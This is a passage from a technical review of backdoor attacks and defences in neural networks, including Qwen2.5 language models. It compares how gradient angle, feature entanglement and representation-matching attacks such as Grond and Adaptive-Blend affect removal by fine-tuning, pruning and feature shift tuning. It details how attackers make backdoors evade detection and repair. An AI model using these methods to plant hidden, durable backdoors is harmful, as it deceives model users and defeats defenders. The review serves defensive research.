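Only the bottom two rows of the table support the hypotheses. The two attacks there have the smallest angles, and they resisted every method except SEAM, which weakened them. Lira and SIG count as orthogonal, yet they survived fine-pruning and NAD, while WaNet, DFST and Instagram had smaller angles and were easy to remove. The angles for Instagram and Reflection differ by only 1.4°. The other five measured angles were between 70° and 75°, and every method cut those attacks' success rates to below 15%. Across all thirteen attacks with a measured angle, the rank correlation between a smaller angle and a higher success rate after repair is about 0.17 for fine-pruning and 0.26 for NAD, where 1 is a perfect match.

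Some of these results also depend on the set-up. On German traffic signs, all four methods cut Lira's success rate to 1% or less, while Instagram's was still 77.8% after fine-pruning. Zhu and colleagues used ANP against Reflection on CIFAR-10 and measured a success rate of 0.7%, compared with 94.3% for Zhang and colleagues. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments and also found that the effectiveness of defences varied substantially with the evaluation set-up.

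Linearity did better at predicting whether trigger inversion would find a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of this kind, searches for a small input change that makes the model assign images of all classes to one class. On CIFAR-10, it flagged six of the seven attacks with a linearity score above 0.9 and none of the six with a score below that. The pattern did not hold on the traffic signs, where Neural Cleanse flagged Reflection and Composite but missed Blend. However, Zhang and colleagues had measured these attacks' linearity only on CIFAR-10.

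Results from clustering defences fit the account less well. The hypothesis is that more linear backdoors produce better-separated clusters. But one clustering method, activation clustering, caught every poisoned image from SIG, Instagram, DFST and WaNet, which all had linearity of 0.82 or less, and none from Dynamic, a patch attack with linearity of 0.99.

The twelfth defence is a classifier that uses only a network's weights. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks for each of three attacks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 1.00 for the patch, 0.84 for Blend and 0.62 for WaNet. WaNet was the least linear of the three, but Blend was as linear as the patch and harder to detect, so linearity can't be the only factor in how easily an attack is detected.

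### Changing the angle on purpose

The triggers of different attacks differ in many ways besides the angle, so comparing attacks can't isolate its effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore took three triggers (a patch, Blend and WaNet) and varied six aspects of the training. The poisoning rate hardly mattered between 1% and 50%. The other five changes each lowered the angle in at least some cases: training the network to be less confident about the target label, limiting the attack to one class, adding correctly labelled images with random noise patterns, keeping the activations close to those of a clean network, and keeping the weights close to those of a clean network.

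Limiting the attack to one class, which Zhang and colleagues call label-specific poisoning, had the largest effect. They trained the network to respond to the trigger only on images of a victim class, so it had to recognize the class as well as the trigger. The patch's angle fell from about 79° to between 47° and 50°. NAD reduced the success rate to 0.8% for the ordinary patch backdoor, but left it at 43.1% for one that made the network classify cats as frogs. Fine-pruning left success rates of 1.0% and 50.1%, respectively.

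The choice of classes mattered as much as the angle. When the patch made the network classify airplanes as cars or horses as trucks, the attack succeeded only about 12% of the time after NAD, although the horse attack had the smallest angle of the three. The cat attack also survived NAD best with Blend and WaNet. Cats and frogs may share more of the features the network uses than horses and trucks do, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

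A small angle was not enough to protect a backdoor. Keeping the weights close to those of a clean network lowered WaNet's angle to 54.2°, but fine-pruning still cut the attack's success rate to 2.0% and NAD cut it to 2.9%. A label-specific backdoor likely differs because the network must identify the class, such as a cat, before the trigger has any effect, so the backdoor depends on the class features. Keeping the weights close to those of a clean network changes how the network stores the backdoor without making it depend on those features.

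In the same experiments, overlapping representations hid the poisoned images but did not prevent repair of the network. When Zhang and colleagues kept WaNet's activations close to those of a clean network, activation clustering went from finding all the poisoned images to finding none. NAD still reduced the backdoored network's attack success rate to 1.0%.

### Reconciling the theorem with the experiments

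The theorem covers only one kind of repair, further training on clean data for the ordinary task. It doesn't apply to pruning, which works best when the backdoor has its own neurons, as Liu and colleagues found in 2018. A well-separated backdoor can therefore survive clean training and still be removed by pruning.

NAD's success is harder to explain, because it also relies on clean data. It nearly eliminated the *BadNets* backdoor, which 100 epochs of clean training had left intact. Part of the explanation may be that matching attention maps is an extra objective with its own gradient. This gradient need not be at right angles to the backdoor's, even if the clean task's gradient is.

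That explains why separated backdoors can be easy to remove, but not why some overlapping ones are so hard to remove. One possible reason is that, at the angles Zhang and colleagues measured, the clean task and the backdoor change the weights in partly the same direction, so the clean training in a repair may reinforce the backdoor. The results for label-specific attacks suggest another reason, that the backdoor uses features the task needs. Either reason would support the prediction that a shared backdoor survives because the task needs the same weights.

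Zhang and colleagues can't settle this because they didn't include plain fine-tuning among the defences they ran on every attack. They relate the angle to pruning and unlearning, but the theorem is about clean training.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of clean training alone in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They planted two backdoors in a small Qwen2.5 language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, then fine-tuned it on clean reviews. One backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The cosine between its gradient and the clean gradient was 0.20, an angle of about 78°. The other backdoor had a cosine of 0.60, or about 53°, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

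By the 70° standard, the first of these backdoors was orthogonal and should have been the safer one. The order of the results fits the one-step formula better, because the backdoor with more overlap in the same direction survived better. The formula doesn't explain why the first backdoor weakened at all, since its cosine was also positive, but it covers only one step, and the angle can change during training. The comparison is also loose, because Cui and colleagues measured gradients at the model's final-layer activations rather than its weights, and the two backdoors had different triggers.

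Another of their results suggests more directly that training on the ordinary task kept the backdoor working. After the clean-up, they trained a larger Qwen2.5 model further on mathematics and programming. Its accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%, and the aligned backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. When they mixed clean film reviews into this further training, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time.

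There may be a limit to how closely an attacker can align a backdoor with the clean task. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a defence that looks for weight changes at an unusual angle to those of normal training. To test it, the researchers added a penalty that pushed the backdoor's weight changes towards normal ones. At penalty strengths up to 0.27, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time without the defence, and a strict setting of the defence removed it completely with little effect on ordinary performance. From 0.28 upwards, the backdoor hardly worked even without the defence. In these models, a backdoor needed weight changes that differed somewhat in direction from normal ones. This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' result, in which the aligned backdoor was still about 53° away from the clean task.

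Zhu and colleagues used the same straight-line approximation to derive two conditions for removing a backdoor completely. The repair must reverse the weight change that created the backdoor, and it must be at right angles to the clean task. A repair can meet both conditions only if the backdoor was at right angles to the clean task. Otherwise, reversing a weight change of length s moves the weights by s cos α along the clean task's direction. This is 0.19s at BadNets' angle and 0.73s at Composite's, so on this account removal should reduce accuracy more as the overlap grows.

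Zhu and colleagues' own defence searches for input changes that act like the trigger and trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. On CIFAR-10 it cut the success rate of *BadNets* to 1.1% and that of SIG to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points for *BadNets* and 10.5 points for SIG. Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger loss to low orthogonality, but Zhang and colleagues had measured SIG's orthogonality at 72.2°, where 90° is fully orthogonal. Zhu and colleagues also used different settings for the attacks they considered hard, including a much weaker penalty for disturbing the clean task. Those settings probably caused some of the extra loss.

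Zhu and colleagues took the two attacks by Qi and colleagues that leave some triggered images correctly labelled, and added a term that pulled triggered representations towards those of the target class. Repair still removed the backdoors, leaving attack success rates of 2.3% and 9.6%, but it lowered clean accuracy by an average of 17.6 points, about twice the 9.0 points lost without the added term.

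A defender who knows the trigger can sometimes suppress an overlapping backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a network on triggered images with correct labels, the success rate of the Reflection attack fell to 2.6%, and clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point. But brief retraining with two poisoned images and a few clean ones raised the success rate back to 70.8%, so the weights probably still contained much of the backdoor.

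## Attacks that train triggered and clean representations to match

An attacker who controls training can make representations overlap directly, by adding a penalty for any difference between triggered and clean inputs. The attacker then minimizes

L_clean + L_backdoor + λ D(Z_c, Z_b).

The first term is the model's error on clean inputs, and the second is its error in producing the attacker's chosen output on triggered inputs. Z_c and Z_b are the sets of latent representations the model computes for clean and triggered inputs, D is a distance between the two sets, and λ is the weight of the penalty. When λ is zero, this is an ordinary backdoor attack.

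If Z_c includes clean inputs of every class, the two sets can't match completely. The model's answer depends only on the representation, so identical sets of representations would give identical sets of answers. If a model with ten equally common classes sends 97% of triggered inputs to the target class, then guessing "triggered" whenever the model predicts that class is correct for 97% of triggered inputs and about 90% of clean ones. A close match is possible only with clean inputs of the target class, but that is enough to defeat a clustering defence, because it examines one class at a time.

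### Three distances between representations

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, measure the distance with a second network, called a discriminator. It takes a latent representation and estimates whether the input had the trigger. Its training lowers its error, L_D, while the classifier's training minimizes

L(f(x), y) − λ L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)).

D is the discriminator, H(x) is the representation of input x, and B(x) is 1 if x has the trigger and 0 if not. L covers both the ordinary task and the backdoor, because y is the attacker's label when x has the trigger. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's total loss falls when the discriminator makes mistakes.

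A standard result connects this contest to a distance. If the discriminator is as good as possible and receives equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, its average error is

log 2 − JS(p_c, p_b),

where p_c and p_b are the two distributions of representations and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when they are identical. Raising the error of an ideal discriminator therefore brings the distributions together. A real discriminator is weaker, so fooling it doesn't prove that the distributions match, and a different test might still separate them. The method can use any hidden layer, but the defences that Tan and Shokri wanted to evade usually examine the last one before the output.

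Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that turns one set of points into another. Their attack also learns the trigger, a faint noise pattern computed for each image, so training can reduce the penalty by changing either the trigger or the model. According to *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022), the attack compares outputs of the penultimate layer and uses the "sliced" form of the distance. This form projects all the representations onto a direction, sorts the clean and triggered values separately, and compares them in order. For n inputs of each kind, the squared distance along one direction is

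(1/n) Σ (a_i − b_i)²,

where a_i and b_i are the i-th smallest clean and triggered values. The sliced distance averages this over many directions. If the clean values are −1 and +1 and the triggered ones −3 and +3, the two averages are equal, but the squared distance is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The penalty therefore also reduces differences in spread, which a comparison of averages would miss.

The third attack, *DEFEAT* (Zhao and colleagues, 2022), adapts an imperceptible change to the image and constrains the latent representation during training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups all three as attacks whose loss directly reduces the difference between backdoor and benign features. It puts *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong and colleagues, 2022) in the same group. That attack entangles the two kinds of features using a trigger that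 changes less than 1% of an image's pixels. Owners who watermark their models can use a related penalty, the soft nearest neighbour loss.

### Hiding from cluster tests

Tan and Shokri trained two standard image networks, DenseNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, with a small white square as the trigger. They tested both ordinary and matched backdoors against two defences that filter the training data. The first, activation clustering, splits the images in each class into clusters. Tan and Shokri scored the split with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters separate poisoned from clean images perfectly and about 0 when the split is random. Assuming that the defender discarded the correct cluster, they then retrained the network on the remaining images and measured the attack success rate.

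| Network and data | Rand index, ordinary | Rand index, matched | Success after retraining, ordinary | Success after retraining, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.271 | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.642 | 1.1% | 74.3% |

Matching hid the poisoned images almost completely in only one of the four cases. In the last row, clustering still separated most of the poisoned images from the clean ones, but the attack worked 74.3% of the time after retraining. A few leftover poisoned images can replant a backdoor, so the success rate after retraining overstates how well the images were hidden.

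The second filter, spectral signatures, finds the direction along which a class's representations vary most and discards the images that lie furthest along it. With ordinary backdoors, at most 2.4% of the poisoned images remained. With matched ones, between 47% and 69% remained, and the trigger worked on the retrained networks 90% to 97% of the time. On the traffic signs, the filter did worse than chance, discarding about 69% of the images with the target label but only 32% of the poisoned ones in DenseNet and 46% in VGG.

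Both filters used representations from the attacker's network. A defender who has the training data can instead train a new network on it in the ordinary way. Both filters would then work almost perfectly, as they did on Tan and Shokri's networks with ordinary backdoors. Matching therefore hides the poisoned training images only from a defender who relies on the attacker's network to find them. This technique would matter more to a customer who receives only the finished model and looks for unusual clusters among the inputs it processes.

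Doan and colleagues report that their attack has a high success rate and is stealthy in both the input and latent spaces on several benchmark data sets. Zhao and colleagues also report high attack success without seriously harming the model's ordinary performance. But a backdoor that is hard to detect in the latent space can still be easy to remove.

### Surviving pruning and fine-tuning

Tan and Shokri's pruning test gave the defender the true trigger, which is an unrealistic advantage. The defender compared each neuron's average activation on clean and triggered images and deleted the neurons with the largest differences first. In VGG on CIFAR-10, this removed the matched backdoor completely only after clean accuracy had fallen to 20% (random guessing would give 10%).

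This is good evidence that the task and the backdoor shared neurons in that network, but it comes from one network and one data set. Pruning had failed against the ordinary backdoor in two of the four combinations of network and data, so a backdoor can resist pruning without matching. The matched backdoor needed much more training to resist pruning than to evade the two filters. Tan and Shokri didn't fine-tune the network after pruning, although Liu and colleagues had shown a year earlier that fine-tuning could restore accuracy without restoring a backdoor that shared neurons with the task.

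Another of their attacks survives pruning without matching the clean and triggered distributions. They trained a network to produce much weaker activations in its backdoor neurons while preserving the signals those neurons carried. The backdoor neurons were still separate from the ordinary ones, but the differences between clean and triggered activations became so small that the defender pruned ordinary neurons first. This sharply reduced accuracy and raised the attack success rate, because the backdoor's signal became relatively stronger.

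Tan and Shokri did not test whether fine-tuning removes a matched backdoor. The answer may depend on how the network produces the match. If the trigger activates the features the network uses to recognize the target class, removing the backdoor could harm performance on the ordinary task. But if earlier layers compute the trigger's effect separately, as in the example with two features, pruning those layers might remove the backdoor with little harm to that performance.

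### Traces in the neurons and weights

Training triggered and clean representations to match may still leave the backdoor detectable in other ways. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* measures how far a backdoor is from the model's ordinary task, and argues that matching the representations may not reduce this distance. Matching lowers one part of the measure but raises another by making triggered inputs less likely to occur in ordinary data.

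Xu, Liu and colleagues looked for traces in the network's parameters. Their study covers 12 existing attacks and 17 defences: four that prune, five that fine-tune, five that detect backdoored models, two that detect triggered inputs, and one that finds poisoned images during training. They ran the nine pruning and fine-tuning defences against all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, but most detection tests covered only their new attack and a few others.

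The 12 attacks do not include those by Tan and Shokri, Doan and colleagues, or Zhao and colleagues. The most similar is SSDT, whose training loss has extra terms that make triggered and ordinary inputs harder to distinguish, and whose trigger works only on chosen source classes. DFST is somewhat less similar. Its training discourages the network from relying on simple trigger features. Adap-blend, one of Qi and colleagues' attacks, leaves some triggered images correctly labelled and does not require control over training.

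To find the neurons involved, Xu, Liu and colleagues used a measure called trigger-activated change. For neuron k in layer l, it is the average over clean images x of

‖f_lk(x) − f_lk(G(x))‖,

where f_lk is the neuron's output and G(x) is the same image with the trigger. Matching can't reduce this to zero for every neuron. If the trigger makes a network classify cats as frogs, a triggered cat's representation may lie among those of clean frogs, but it has still moved away from the clean cats. A backdoor is easy to remove when a few neurons account for most of that movement and the ordinary task doesn't need them.

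Xu, Liu and colleagues found such neurons in the existing attacks, including those designed to hide in feature space. For ten of the attacks, they deleted neurons whose trigger-activated change exceeded a threshold, and for each attack they found a threshold that removed the backdoor while keeping accuracy high. Deleting neurons this way requires the trigger, as does subtracting the trigger's direction, so it is not a defence. The method also measures activations, although they describe their finding as being about parameter space.

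More direct evidence comes from CLP, a defence that uses only the network's weights. It calculates how strongly each channel (a group of outputs from one filter) could amplify a change in its input, and prunes the channels where this is unusually high. Another defence, FT-SAM, fine-tunes the network in a way that reduces unusually large weights. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets. Grond is the new attack from the same study.

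| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CLP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 (93.1) | 44.0 (91.1) | 71.7 (92.4) | 49.0 (89.0) | 2.8 (92.0) |
| SSDT | 90.3 (93.7) | 0.7 (93.7) | 0.8 (93.4) | 1.2 (93.7) | 0.6 (93.2) |
| DFST | 100.0 (95.2) | 2.1 (95.0) | 93.8 (94.8) | 3.5 (92.4) | 0.0 (94.7) |
| Adap-blend | 99.7 (92.7) | 98.7 (92.4) | 95.5 (92.1) | 99.6 (92.5) | 22.4 (91.2) |
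| Grond | 98.0 (93.4) | 94.3 (91.8) | 99.7 (93.1) | 87.9 (93.3) | 80.1 (92.0) |

SSDT, the closest to the matching attacks, was the easiest of the five to remove. Even plain fine-tuning eliminated it without reducing accuracy, while the ordinary BadNets patch partly survived. Adap-blend almost completely evaded weight inspection, so not every attack that hides in feature space is obvious in the weights.

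Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that every existing attack failed against at least one of the nine defences. However, they count an attack as defeated once its success rate falls below 60%, which is a lenient standard. A defender also doesn't know in advance which defence will work. FT-SAM was the most reliable on CIFAR-10, where no existing attack had a success rate above 24% against it.

The defences worked less well on 200 classes of larger ImageNet photographs, with a newer network design. SSDT still succeeded 76% of the time after FT-SAM and 94% after CLP. Xu, Liu and colleagues had shortened FT-SAM's training for this test because the usual schedule reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%. They argue that this did not weaken the defence, since FT-SAM usually converges within 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, but convergence on CIFAR-10 doesn't show how long FT-SAM needs on ImageNet.

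FT-SAM's results also vary widely between studies. On German traffic signs, Xu, Liu and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of a BadNets patch to 0.5%. Iwahana and colleagues tested it on the same data set and kind of network, and their patch still worked every time, even though they gave the defender more clean data. Their trigger was a sunflower image instead of a tiny square, and they poisoned 10% of the training data instead of 5%. Success on one set-up is therefore weak evidence that repair would remove a matched backdoor in general.

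### Spreading the backdoor across neurons

Xu, Liu and colleagues designed the Grond attack to avoid concentrating the backdoor in a few prominent neurons. Its trigger is a faint pattern that contains general features of the target class, and the attacker adds it only to training images that already belong to that class. After each pass through the data, the attacker finds channels that are unusually sensitive to changes in their input and replaces their weights with the layer's average. This forces the backdoor to spread over many neurons. In effect, the attacker runs a pruning defence during training so that the remaining backdoor can withstand similar defences later.

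Grond kept a success rate of at least 80% after each of the nine repairs on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy stayed above 90%. When Xu, Liu and colleagues used the true trigger to find and delete the neurons with the highest trigger-activated change, clean accuracy fell too, which suggests that the task and the backdoor used the same neurons. Grond doesn't penalize differences between triggered and clean representations, but in two-dimensional plots they overlapped more for the target class when the network was trained with the weight-replacement step.

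A controlled comparison supports the idea that spreading the backdoor made it more durable. In one network, with the same trigger, the attack's success rate after FT-SAM was 2.4% without the replacement step and 92.0% with it. Adding the step to existing attacks also made them more resistant to ANP, a pruning defence. The gain was large for BadNets, Blend and Adap-blend, but small for WaNet and two other attacks with nearly invisible triggers. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that such small changes to an image can activate a backdoor only through a few prominent features.

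Grond's resistance also depends on the network and the labels. In DenseNet, FT-SAM reduced its success rate to between 17% and 24%. When Xu, Liu and colleagues put the trigger on images from other classes and changed their labels, FT-SAM cut the success rate from 100% to zero at a poisoning rate of 5%, but FT-SAM failed at 0.5%. They attribute the weaker resistance to the false labels, which disrupt the link between an image's ordinary features and its true class. With correct labels, the network learns the trigger alongside features of the target class, and learning them together may protect the backdoor as much as spreading it does.

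Detection gave similar results. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained 20 Grond networks at a poisoning rate of 5%, and none of the five model detectors flagged more than five of them. But the defence that examines training data found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images. At a rate of 1%, it found 208 of the 500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 6,690 clean ones. The attack's advantage is greatest when the customer receives the model without its training data.

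### Repair by reconstructing trigger-activated changes

Trigger-activated change would be a useful guide to repair if a defender could estimate it without the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025. For each class k, their method finds the smallest shift s_k that would make the network assign every clean image to that class when added to the image's latent representation. It minimizes

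½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (z_i + s_k) ≥ 0

for every other class j and every clean image i, where z_i is the image's representation and w_j is the list of weights that the last layer uses to score class j. This is a convex problem, so a solver can find the best answer reliably.

Iwahana and colleagues expect the target class to need an unusually small shift, because backdoor training moves its boundary closer to the clean images of other classes. To find it, they score each class by how many standard deviations the length of its shift is above or below the average. With ten classes, the lowest possible score is −3. The target classes of the six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks scored between −2.35 and −2.92, while the lowest score in a network without a backdoor was −1.48.

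The repair then fine-tunes the network on ordinary clean images and on clean representations with the target class's shift added, which the network must still assign to their original classes. Across the six attacks, the average success rate fell to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on traffic signs and 0.4% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 points respectively. These figures are for a defender with 5% of the training data. With 1%, average accuracy on traffic signs dropped from 94.2% to 70.2%.

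Pruning neurons chosen with the same estimated shifts worked much less well. On CIFAR-10, pruning left an average attack success rate of 46.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning afterwards did not lower it. For the BadNets patch, pruning reduced the success rate to 37.7%, but fine-tuning on clean data brought it back to 100%. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) exploit a similar effect in *Poison-then-Hide*, with a backdoor that stays dormant until the customer fine-tunes the model.

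Iwahana and colleagues tested their repair on BadNets, Trojan, Blend, WaNet, IAB and Lira, none of which matches triggered and clean representations. They cite Grond and the attacks by Tan and Shokri, Doan and colleagues, and Zhong and colleagues as examples that hide in a model's internal features, but they did not test any of these, or any attack designed to evade their method.

A matched backdoor should be harder for this method to find. In the earlier example with two features, a backdoor with its own feature gives the last layer a shortcut to the target class. The smallest shift that moves every clean input to the boundary is 0.5 on each feature, a length of about 0.71. If the last layer uses only f1, the smallest shift has a length of 1, whether or not the trigger can change f1. A backdoor that works entirely through f1 would therefore not make the target class look unusual.

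The repair may still work if the defender cannot identify the target class. When Iwahana and colleagues skipped that step and fine-tuned with shifts for randomly chosen classes, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 still fell to 4.7%, while accuracy dropped by 3.1 points. Training the network to tolerate the smallest shift might not affect a closely matched backdoor, however, because its triggered inputs lie among genuine members of the target class, well past the boundary.

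## Low-rate data poisoning and repair by feature shift tuning

An attacker can match representations directly only by controlling training. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that an attacker who only poisons data may produce a similar overlap unintentionally by poisoning very few images. In their tests, ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors planted with many poisoned images, but not the same backdoors planted with few. They attributed this to entangled representations and designed a repair to separate them. The repair works very well on small image classifiers, but the evidence for their explanation is weaker.

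### Fine-tuning at different poisoning rates

Min and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%. They used four attacks: the BadNets patch; Blend; SSBA, which computes a different faint pattern for each image; and the label-consistent attack, which poisons only images of the target class and keeps their correct labels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so this last attack can poison at most 10% of the data.

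The defender had about 1,000 clean images, equal to 2% of the training set. One repair fine-tuned the whole network. The other, linear probing, retrained only the last layer and left the feature extractor unchanged.

At poisoning rates of 10% and above, both repairs worked. Linear probing did better: it cut the success rate of every attack to below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 2.5 points. At lower poisoning rates both repairs failed, except that the label-consistent attack could still be removed at a rate of 5%. The table gives averages over the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, and includes two more repairs that first replace the last layer's weights with random ones.

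| Repair | Last layer | Feature extractor | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | Original | 89.94% | 94.68% |
| Linear probing | Retrained | Original | 90.91% | 94.35% |
| Fine-tuning | Retrained | Retrained | 74.36% | 92.61% |
| Fine-tuning with a fresh last layer | Random, then trained | Retrained | 52.60% | 93.64% |
| Extractor tuning | Random and frozen | Retrained | 15.11% | 91.81% |

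To explain the failures, Min and colleagues plotted the network's representations for the Blend attack using t-SNE, a method that flattens vectors with many entries into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed a clearly separate group. At 1%, they were mixed in with clean images of the target class. Min and colleagues reasoned that a new last layer can separate the two kinds of image only when their representations are already apart, and that the feature extractor has to change when they are mixed.

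The repairs with a random last layer test this idea. Random weights turn the old representations into meaningless scores. If the last layer is frozen, only the feature extractor can correct those scores, whereas a trainable last layer can adapt to the old representations, so the extractor needs to change less. In the plots, triggered images moved away from the target class after extractor tuning, but stayed mixed with it after fine-tuning in which the random last layer was also trained.

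Individual results varied around the averages. At a 1% poisoning rate, the label-consistent attack still succeeded 65% of the time after extractor tuning. At 0.5%, SSBA succeeded only half the time before any repair, so its low success rates afterwards are weaker evidence that the repair worked.

### Feature shift tuning

Extractor tuning cost nearly three points of accuracy, because a random last layer is a poor classifier. Feature shift tuning lets the last layer learn, but pushes it away from its old weights. It minimizes

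L(θ, w) + α ⟨w, w₀⟩ subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖.

L is the network's error on clean images, θ denotes the weights of the feature extractor and w those of the last layer, and w₀ is the value of w in the backdoored network. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it is large when w and w₀ point in similar directions. The number α sets how strongly tuning pushes w away from w₀, and was 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

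The defender first gives the last layer random weights and keeps the backdoored feature extractor. For each batch of clean images, the defender updates both the extractor and the last layer with a training step to reduce L. The gradient of the penalty with respect to w is αw₀, so a step of size η on the last layer also subtracts ηαw₀ from w. The defender then rescales w to the length of w₀ before the next batch.

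Without the rescaling, the penalty could decrease without bound. When w points away from w₀, their inner product is negative, and doubling w makes it twice as negative, so the penalty would soon outweigh the error on the images. Rescaling fixes the length of w, so the inner product depends only on the angle between w and w₀ and is lowest when w = −w₀.

That extreme case shows why changing the last layer also changes the features. Apart from constant terms, a class's score is the product of its weights and the image's representation. If w became −w₀ and the representations stayed the same, every score would change sign, and the class that had the highest score would have the lowest. The network could then classify clean images correctly only by changing their representations. In practice the error term keeps w well short of −w₀, but training still pushes the extractor to change the representations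 for the same reason.

No clean image contains the trigger, so this objective doesn't directly constrain how the network represents triggered images. As with matched backdoors, the outcome depends on whether the earlier layers compute the trigger's effect separately from the ordinary evidence for the target class. Ideally, a defender would push the representations of triggered images away directly, but the defender can't compute them without the trigger, so Min and colleagues use the old last-layer weights as a stand-in.

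Tests of feature shift tuning on CIFAR-10 covered 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with no poisoning rate above 5%. Ten epochs of tuning cut the average attack success rate from 87.81% to 0.52%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. No attack succeeded more than 3.1% of the time. With only 50 clean images, the overall success rate stayed below 2%. On German traffic signs, attack success fell from 82.13% to 0.41% and accuracy from 97.40% to 96.17%.

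The repair reduced accuracy more in a larger, pretrained image transformer on TinyImageNet, from 85.22% to 79.67%. The average attack success rate fell from 95.41% to 0.19%. Min and colleagues give no figures for a clean network after the same repair, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy loss is related to the backdoor.

### An attack designed to suppress separation

If low poisoning rates produce entanglement by accident, an attacker might increase it on purpose. Qi and colleagues designed attacks that do this by leaving some triggered images correctly labelled. They call these regularization samples, and the mislabelled triggered images payload samples.

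Regularization samples also weaken the backdoor, because they make the network rely on more than the trigger. To compensate, the attacker trains on fainter or partial versions of the trigger and uses the full version only at test time. Varying the partial versions also scatters the poisoned images, making them less likely to form one tight cluster. Adaptive-Blend, the Adap-blend attack mentioned earlier, applies this design to the Blend trigger, and Adaptive-Patch applies it to small patches.

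Qi and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. For each image, let a be its average distance to images in its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The image's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the average is close to zero when the groups are mixed. Each attack in the table used 150 payload samples, or 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set. SPECTRE was the strongest of the four clustering defences that Qi and colleagues tried.

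| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Silhouette score | Payload samples found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 0.47 | 100.0% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 0.26 | 96.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 0.11 | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 0.09 | 0.0% |

Neither part of the design was enough by itself. When the attack used altered triggers but no regularization samples, SPECTRE still found 67.3% of the payload. When it used regularization samples but the ordinary trigger, SPECTRE found 28.0%, and the attack worked only about half the time. More regularization hid the attack better but weakened it further. With 450 regularization samples, Adaptive-Blend's success rate was 56.5%. The attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 payload samples, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway.

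Feature shift tuning almost completely removed the Adaptive-Blend backdoor from ResNet-18. Min and colleagues report that the attack's success rate fell from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10, where accuracy dropped by half a point, and from 92.43% to 0.68% on traffic signs. In their t-SNE plot of the CIFAR-10 network, triggered images lay among images of the target class before tuning and were separate from them afterwards.

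They also built their own version of Tan and Shokri's attack, which uses a discriminator to push the representations of clean and triggered inputs to match. Feature shift tuning reduced the attack's success rate from between 59% and 99.5% to less than 1% in all six cases, and accuracy fell by about 1.4 points on average. Tan and Shokri did not run this repair test. The result suggests that Tan and Shokri's backdoor can be removed with clean data even though it is well hidden, provided the new version matched the representations as closely as the original did.

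The method did less well on VGG-19, a network whose classifier has several layers. Applying the penalty to the last layer alone failed, so Min and colleagues applied it to the whole classifier. The attacks' average success rate then fell to 6.2%, but Adaptive-Blend still worked 45.4% of the time, down from 66.8% before the repair.

### How strong the case for entanglement is

Min and colleagues support their causal claim with plots and with the success of repairs that force the features to move. The plots that compare poisoning rates cover only the Blend attack, at rates of 10% and 1%. A t-SNE plot can also show groups as mixed when a flat boundary would separate them in the full space.

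Qi and colleagues got a different result with the same kind of trigger. Their t-SNE plots showed separate clusters for ordinary Blend at a poisoning rate of only 0.3%. When they reduced the poisoned images to 50, or 0.1% of the data, SPECTRE still found 84% of them. Qi and colleagues used a smaller network and looked at poisoned training images, whereas Min and colleagues looked at test images, so both results may be right. But a low poisoning rate evidently doesn't guarantee that poisoned and clean images will be too entangled for a good clustering method to separate.

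BadNets is harder to explain this way. In Qi and colleagues' tests, it had the most clearly separated representations of any attack, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. In Min and colleagues' tests at 1%, it survived linear probing and fine-tuning almost untouched, with attack success rates of 100% and 99.8%. Separation allows a new last layer to exclude triggered images, but training on clean data doesn't necessarily find that layer. In the earlier example with two features, fine-tuning left the fully separate backdoor in place because clean data gave its weight no gradient.

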